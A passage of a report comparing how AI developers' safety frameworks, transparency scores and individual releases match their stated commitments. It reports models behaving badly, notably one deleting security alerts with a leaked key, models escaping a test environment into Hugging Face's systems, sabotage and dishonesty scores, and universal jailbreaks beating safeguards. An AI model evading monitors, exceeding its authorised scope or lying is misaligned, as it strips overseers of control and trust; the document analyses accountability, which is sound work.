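Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the watchdog group AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework makes more detailed promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their frameworks.

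### Expert judgement in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

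Seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then gave letter grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers can examine the evidence but can't trace how a particular expert used it to reach a grade.

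Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. It rounded the other companies' scores down, and doing the same for OpenAI would give it a C.

For the area on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence, though its own experts did the grading. The institute and SaferAI both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would give. Companies could also get credit in this area without a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none but still got a D−, partly because the experts credited their safety teams, which is just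 below the D given to xAI, which has a framework.

The risk assessment area is better evidence of whether companies do what they describe, because the institute counts only tests that companies have carried out. The experts found that no company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether AI makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it reported that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

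These gaps in practice breach a commitment only if the company had promised to do what it skipped, such as running an uplift trial. Finding a breach would require matching each gap to a clause in force at the time, and the institute grades companies, not individual releases. The report does conclude that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing the contrast between leaders' reassuring public messages and their companies' business conduct and lobbying. The experts also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause and for leaving unclear who can halt a release.

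A company can score badly on some indicators without having broken a commitment. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Larkfield's false announcement about outside testing could therefore earn it a better grade until someone exposed it.

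### Transparency as a skill

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and how the models are used. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models after release. They said more about safety tests, but often didn't describe the methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Anyone relying on a system card needs this information, because a model may do well on a test if the questions were in its training data.

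Scores on the index can depend heavily on how much companies document. In 2023, the researchers scored only what companies had already made public, and the average was 37. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to write transparency reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from new information, which companies published on an average of 16.6 indicators. Publishing some of this information required no change in behaviour. For example, several companies only clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

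In 2025 the average fell back to about 41. The researchers had changed the indicators, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information. Companies that write their own reports may well be more open in other ways too, which would explain part of the gap.

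### Where the scorings disagree

The table compares nine companies that appear in at least two of the first three scorings.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
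| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D | F |

The percentages aren't comparable across columns, because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had taken a step at all, while Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with an ideal. The order of the companies is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic lead every column, and the companies in the lower half of the first column also do poorly in the second.

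The transparency index ranks the companies differently. IBM came clearly first in it, but had met only 53% of the White House indicators and none of those on model weights. OpenAI, first in the table's first column, came second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in every edition. The two studies are a year apart, and they also measured different things. IBM says a great deal about how it builds its models, while OpenAI had published more about testing its models for dangerous abilities. Whether a single index makes a company look "transparent" or "responsible" therefore depends heavily on which index is used.

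### What a zero means

Most of the White House commitments did not require published proof, so a score of zero on them is weak evidence of a breach. *Silent Updates*, a 2026 scorecard of what AI companies disclose after releasing a model, likewise describes a low score as a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure, not as evidence of misconduct.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when the commitment was to publish something. The companies committed to reporting the safety evaluations they had conducted, but by the end of 2024 only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had done so to the scorers' satisfaction. The other 11 appear to have acted inconsistently with the commitment. They could respond that it allows companies to withhold results on dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to disclose, and any that signed in July 2023 could point to the narrow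 scope of the text they signed.

High scores need the same care, because a developer can raise its score without making its models safer. Suppose Larkfield meets 15 of the 30 White House indicators, then publishes a web page describing three safeguards it already had. Its score rises from 50% to 60%. The page may still be useful, since outsiders can now notice if Larkfield drops one of the safeguards.

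Some companies have said they kept commitments for which they got no credit. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues replied that this counted as public reporting, for which Meta had received points, and that information sharing meant passing on something beyond what was public. The White House listed the two as separate commitments, which supports their reading.

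Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. The scorers did not award the point because the commitment required such a programme to cover AI systems, and Salesforce did not say that its programme did. If it did, Salesforce could have earned the point by adding a sentence saying so to its website.

Companies can also have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing every detail of how they guard their model weights may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on model weights, so the others could probably say more without harm. Their argument is convincing for disclosing that a safeguard exists, such as a programme for detecting insider threats, but less convincing for disclosing how it works.

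Companies may also have legal reasons to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed framework could expose a developer to liability, and that a company with strong internal practices might score badly because it wrote little down. They answer that frameworks exist to make companies accountable, and that accountability includes this exposure. They respond to the complaint that nuclear power is too demanding a comparison for a young industry by saying that they deliberately chose an aspirational standard, since investors and regulators may expect similar assurance from AI companies.

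### Do companies respond to scores?

The transparency index offers some evidence that companies respond to being scored. Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published new information for the second edition, and several set up internal procedures to do so. Scores later fell, which suggests that the effect can fade.

The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. If so, publishing a ranking would push the worst performers to disclose more but have much less effect on the companies that build the most capable models.

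### Document checks under SB 53

SB 53 gives scorers a legal standard to use in place of their own. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a framework must address:

- thresholds for catastrophic risk
- measures to reduce the risk
- reviews before deployment
- internal governance
- the use of outside evaluators
- cybersecurity
- the handling of safety incidents

The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

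Much of what SB 53 requires can be scored from public documents. A reader can check whether a framework covers all seven subjects, and can compare archived copies to find changes that the developer didn't explain. Yet no published study appears to have scored the frameworks or system cards issued under the law against its requirements. The Future of Life Institute came closest by showing its experts which provisions of the law related to each area, but it told them to treat these as background rather than as scoring criteria.

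It would also be easier for such a check to show that a document mentions a subject than that it treats the subject adequately. A single sentence on cybersecurity might satisfy a yes-or-no indicator without showing whether anyone could steal the model. Scorers who wanted to judge adequacy would need something like SaferAI's graded scale, but they would then be applying a standard that the law may not set.

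Experience with California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, suggests that a legal duty alone won't produce full disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally choose not to comply, because the penalty for not complying is smaller than the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure could invite. A developer could make a similar calculation under SB 53 and write a vague framework that mentions all seven subjects, which would pass a simple document check.

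## Case reports: releases checked against the policy in force

To establish that a company broke a particular promise, someone has to compare what it did for a single release with what the policy in force that day required. A company's overall score can't establish this. Watchdog groups, journalists and members of an online forum have made such comparisons for several releases since August 2025. When critics challenged OpenAI and xAI in this way, neither company denied the main facts, but both replied that the clause did not apply to the model.

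### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. For models treated this way, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for several kinds of protection. The dispute concerns protection against misalignment. The framework's table of thresholds lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment".

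A separate column of the table describes the risks behind each threshold. In it, OpenAI warns that models able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of all other risks. The warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The column that lists the safeguards doesn't mention long-range autonomy.

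OpenAI raised the problem itself in a system card note. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could think the safeguards applied to any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

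OpenAI didn't claim to have the safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop an action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use. It also had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks.

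### Two readings of the same table

The framework supports two readings:

| | Safeguards required for every High rating in cybersecurity | Safeguards required only with long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The Midas Project, Encode and other critics | OpenAI |
| Decisive words | "for large-scale internal deployment", in the safeguards column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", in the risk column |
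| What it means if a model lacks autonomy | OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing this | The requirement never applies |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed the safeguards, or proof that the model lacked autonomy, before large-scale internal use | OpenAI needed neither |

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. The framework lists long-range autonomy as a "Research Category", an area that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally. OpenAI's "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High or Critical abilities in a tracked area. That suggests the requirement depends on both abilities together, as OpenAI later claimed.

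Better evidence of ambiguity comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog group AI Lab Watch. He published *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before the dispute gave anyone a stake in how the framework was read. He thought a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. His post is hostile to OpenAI, so he had no obvious reason to offer the company an excuse.

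An appendix to the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its protections against a misaligned model are good enough, and one or more of them can suffice. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have little use for this claim, because any model that qualified for it would already be exempt. OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative, and the claim's inclusion may be careless drafting, but only the critics' reading gives it a clear purpose.

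The appendix also narrows the practical difference between the readings. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But the appendix says that this proof would come from tests of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the burden of proof. The critics read the policy as requiring OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI read it as allowing the company to go ahead because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous.

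### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, countered that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026).

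An outside test supports OpenAI. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex simulated attacks that require planning over many stages, and the model completed none. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it often made partial progress but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". It also struggled to adapt when its earlier assumptions proved wrong.

Other results in OpenAI's system card are less reassuring. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the newer model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

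In one exercise, the model set off so many security alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The exercise tested hacking ability, so the model was supposed to attack the network, and its behaviour isn't evidence that it would turn on OpenAI. But disabling a monitoring system is close to the risk that the misalignment safeguards are meant to address.

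Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found low rates of covert deception but noted that the gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's case for doing without the safeguards relied heavily on such an argument. But Apollo used short tasks and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could sustain a plan of its own over several days.

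These results don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, but they show that OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the ability, but it skipped the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to be equally cautious about both, but OpenAI had a good reason to be, since it could not measure autonomy well.

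### The allegation and where it stands

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required, and that this also broke SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

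Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, disputed the claim of ambiguity. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be blaming unclear criteria "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". After reading the documents, he said, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Brittney Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's findings, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

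Calvin's view that the text is clear is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's footnote. Calvin and the Midas Project make a stronger argument about timing, that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in the system card for the first model affected, and that explanation excused the company from the requirement. In the card, OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, although Stein-Perlman had publicly pointed out the problem ten months earlier.

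The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a pair of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. The two reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the intrusion clearly demonstrated long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The incident removes OpenAI's February defence for the newer models, because a model that is rated High in cybersecurity and can act alone for days needs the safeguards under either reading of the policy. It isn't evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

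Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI must halt development. One of the framework's tests for Critical is whether a model can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". A model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he acknowledged the flaws they exploited might not be severe enough to meet the test on unknown flaws. The test on new attacks doesn't depend on severity, but whether the attack was new and the target well defended is open to argument. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

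OpenAI says it now monitors all the work its later model Astra does as an agent, including during training and testing, and that a warning triggers a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. In February its monitoring could not intervene this way. OpenAI made the change for a more capable model and after a serious incident, so the Midas Project's complaint may have had little to do with it. In August, six months after promising clearer wording, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

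### The safeguards OpenAI did have

GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating also required safeguards against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had in place at launch. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a monitor to detect dangerous ones, and required customers who often used the model's riskier abilities to verify their identity. The framework therefore affected the release, even though OpenAI set aside the disputed clause.

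Whether these safeguards were good enough is a separate question. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a safeguard on many different harmful requests. They found six that worked on every test example and 14 that worked on most. In a second exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

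OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" and that it would fix them later. It reasoned that jailbreaks are hard to find, that people who use them may still be caught, and that it can respond quickly once it learns of one. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Critics would struggle to show that this decision broke the framework, because "sufficiently" sets no maximum number of jailbreaks. It is easier to challenge a developer over a safeguard it lacks than over one that testers can defeat, and The Midas Project's complaint concerned the misalignment safeguards, where OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring fell short.

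### Grok Code Fast 1 and a numerical limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It followed this with a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. According to Gallagher, the new policy contained an unusually clear rule: xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time.

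AI Lab Watch spotted the mismatch from xAI's own documents. The Information reported it about a month after the release, in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told The Information it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This argument has some merit, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed may never put the model in the kind of situation that MASK tests. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. A coding agent can also do damage by lying about its work, for example by falsely claiming that a program passed its tests.

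The timing reflects worse on xAI than the choice of test. xAI released the model a week after publishing the policy, so it was almost certainly developing the model while writing the limit and could have added an exception for coding tools. Gallagher mentions no such exception. Unless the policy contained one, this is the clearest mismatch among these cases, because xAI set a numerical limit and then reported a score well beyond it.

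xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that came in just under the limit. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49%, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies. A result this close could mean that xAI had started to apply the rule or that the model happened to fall on the right side of it. It could also mean that xAI had trained the model to do better on the test, which would not necessarily make it more honest elsewhere.

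### Gemini 3 Deep Think and an unidentified model

In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

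A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the update was safe to release. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days the public had used a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

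This allegation is weaker than the one against xAI. It compares the standard model with a mode that spends extra effort on each problem, so part of the gap in scores probably comes from the mode. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, also promises evaluations but not their publication, so Google may have kept its promise if it ran the additional tests. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know which model Deep Think was running on or what the tests found. Google's two answers are hard to reconcile, since it had little reason to run more tests if the old ones still applied.

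### Claude Mythos Preview and the meaning of "publicly deploy"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models as a group. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. If it deployed a much more capable model between reports, version 3.0 of the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the analysis. The discussion was due at the time of deployment for public deployments and within 30 days for certain internal ones.

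In April 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, compared these deadlines with the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The dates come mostly from Anthropic's own documents:

- On 24 February, Anthropic began using the model internally.
- Some weeks before 7 April, it gave access to a small group of outside partners. The companies that it later named as launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.
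- On 7 April, it announced the model, said that more than 40 further organisations had access, and published the discussion in a document called an Alignment Risk Update.

The writer mainly argues that the partners' early access counted as a public deployment, so the discussion came weeks late. The writer, who found this problem with the help of Anthropic's own model Claude Opus, calls it a violation under most plausible readings. Anthropic's policy doesn't define public deployment, but in the Mythos system card Anthropic explained the discussion by citing its rule for public deployments of "significantly more capable" models. Anthropic therefore seems to have treated the limited release in April as public. The writer sees no principled reason to count access for 40 organisations as public but not access for the earlier partners, whose software runs much of the internet.

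A reader named Rohin, who doesn't work at Anthropic, defended the company in the comments. He argued that a public deployment naturally means one that the public can use, which Mythos Preview was not. He suggested that Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an earlier system card, or drafted it while still planning a general release. On this reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish the discussion in April and did so voluntarily. The writer agreed that the reading was reasonable but pointed out that the policy would then not cover a release to selected customers. Another commenter objected that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want to be held to them.

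Rohin's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "public", but the writer's is closer to what Anthropic wrote in the system card, so the case against Anthropic is plausible but not proven. It would be stronger if the 40 organisations had also received access before 7 April, but Anthropic hasn't said when they received it.

The post also makes a weaker claim about internal use. The 30 days to publish began only when Anthropic decided that the model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". If Anthropic decided this by 8 March, it had to publish before 7 April. If it decided later, or never, it met the deadline. The policy set no date for this decision, so Anthropic could in principle delay the deadline by delaying the decision.

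It's also unclear whether the model met the test. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". When the writer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its opinion, it produced a strong case that this increase was enough to meet the test. The writer disagreed, because a small increase in a very low risk may not be "significant", and concluded that the matter was uncertain.

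Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, but it corrected other points in the Alignment Risk Update three days after publishing it. In one correction, Anthropic (2026) clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. An outsider could hardly have found this false or unclear statement, since only Anthropic and its testers knew what they had tested.

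The writer considered the missed deadline minor in itself, but worried about what it suggested about Anthropic's ability to follow a checklist. The delay could still have mattered to the partners. Unless Anthropic briefed them privately, they spent those weeks using the model without an analysis of risks that Anthropic considered higher than before.

### Releases that developers held back

A safety framework should sometimes delay or prevent a release. Developers have held models back, but it is hard to find a case where a written clause clearly required them to.

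Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic cites no rule in its policy when it explains this decision in the system card's summary. It also introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before allowing wider internal use as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. IST describes the review as new, so it looks more like an extra precaution than an established requirement.

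OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It then used the failures to develop new tests and improve the model's alignment, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The closest clause in the Preparedness Framework says OpenAI will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" if they don't seem to be working. This requires only a review, so OpenAI may have done more than it had promised by pausing access. The summary of OpenAI's account doesn't mention the clause.

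GPT-6.1 Astra is the most prominent example. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The framework's thresholds cover a model's capabilities, not its tendency to exceed instructions. That tendency would still matter under the appendix on misalignment, which allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe by showing that it consistently follows instructions. If OpenAI was relying on that argument, the test results would have undermined it and given the company a reason under the framework to wait. It's unclear whether OpenAI reasoned this way or simply judged the model too risky to sell.

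Knowing why a company delayed a model helps predict what it will do next. A company that delays a model because its framework requires it should also delay the next model that meets the same conditions, while a company that delays at its own discretion might release the next one if a competitor is ahead. Either decision can be sensible, but only a required delay is evidence that the framework constrains the company.

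### What case reports can't measure

Critics choose cases because something looks wrong. They rarely write about a system card that appeared on time with every required test, so a collection of case reports will make developers look less reliable than they are. It will also omit any breach that left no public evidence.

Nobody has published how many checks critics have made, so the number of known cases can't be turned into a rate. Suppose twelve developers each make five major releases a year, and each release has to satisfy ten clauses that outsiders can check, for a total of 600 possible breaches. If critics had checked all 600 and missed nothing, four breaches would be a rate of 0.7%. If they had checked only 20, the rate would be 20%.

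The selection of cases is also biased against developers that disclose more. Critics built all four cases largely from the developers' own publications: OpenAI's note about ambiguous wording, xAI's honesty score, Google's test result and later model card, and Anthropic's dates. A company that had published none of this would have been harder to accuse, except on the simpler charge of failing to publish, which Google faced over its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

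Critics also have to rely on public documents. They couldn't read the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning on GPT-5.3-Codex, and they don't know when Anthropic assessed the risks of using Mythos Preview internally. Internal records might show that the developers complied, or that staff had raised the same objections before release. Compliant decisions are even harder to see. If a safety team delays a launch by a month to finish a test, outsiders may never learn about the earlier date. Companies can also choose which delays to announce, and have a reason to publicise the ones that make them look careful.

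A better estimate would require someone to choose the releases before knowing whether they complied. A watchdog group could, for example, list every major release in a quarter, pick some at random, check each against all the clauses that applied, and publish every result, including those where it found no breach. That would give a breach rate for promises that outsiders can check. For promises about internal use, such as the one at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex, the group would also need access to the developer's records.

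## Changing the policy instead of the release

Critics compare a release with the policy in force on the day it comes out. A developer can pass this check by changing the policy first, as Larkfield did when it deleted its requirement for outside testing nine days before a launch. Anyone who had relied on that requirement still lost the outside testing it promised.

A developer that can rewrite its safety policy at any time can always avoid breaking it by changing the rules before a release that would violate them. But developers will get some rules wrong and should correct them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

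### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels, which are numbered stages of danger with matching safeguards. Its models were then at level 2. Anthropic promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would have defined level 4, including the tests that would warn that a model was getting close to it.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards, without having published the level 4 tests. When a journalist asked why, Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said it had a defined process for making changes. It also pointed out that it had published capability thresholds for level 4, which is a fair partial defence because only the tests were missing.

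The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the decision. Anthropic wrote that keeping the promise would "add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. But on the web page where Anthropic summarises each version, the entry for March 2025 describes "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped promise.

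Anthropic changed the policy again on 14 May, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The level 3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated" ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer had to protect its model weights from a skilled employee acting alone. It explained that the dangers level 3 was meant to address came mostly from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

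Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, has since suggested another reason. Some people at the company had believed that level 3 meant stopping even employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky (2026) calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both reasons may be true, but Anthropic gave only the first when it made the change.

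### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes most of the demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

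Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said that it may pause in other cases if it sees fit.

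The old pledge was weaker than it looked because even its first version had an escape clause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. In 2024, Anthropic extended the clause to any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They describe version 3.0 as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

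Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic said on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In the new policy, Anthropic sets only a higher threshold and recommends that the industry make such a case, but does not commit to making one itself.

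One way to cross the new threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally improve models ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would improve them 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold by adding that the overall rate must rise. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall rate constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress would have halved without the tools. It reasoned that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, not a constant rate of progress.

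Not every change loosened the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which also cover models that only its own staff use. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports.

### Smaller changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the texts. The table shows some of the changes that lowered the companies' scores.

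| Developer and versions | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards | Commits to it | "May" give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | The argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
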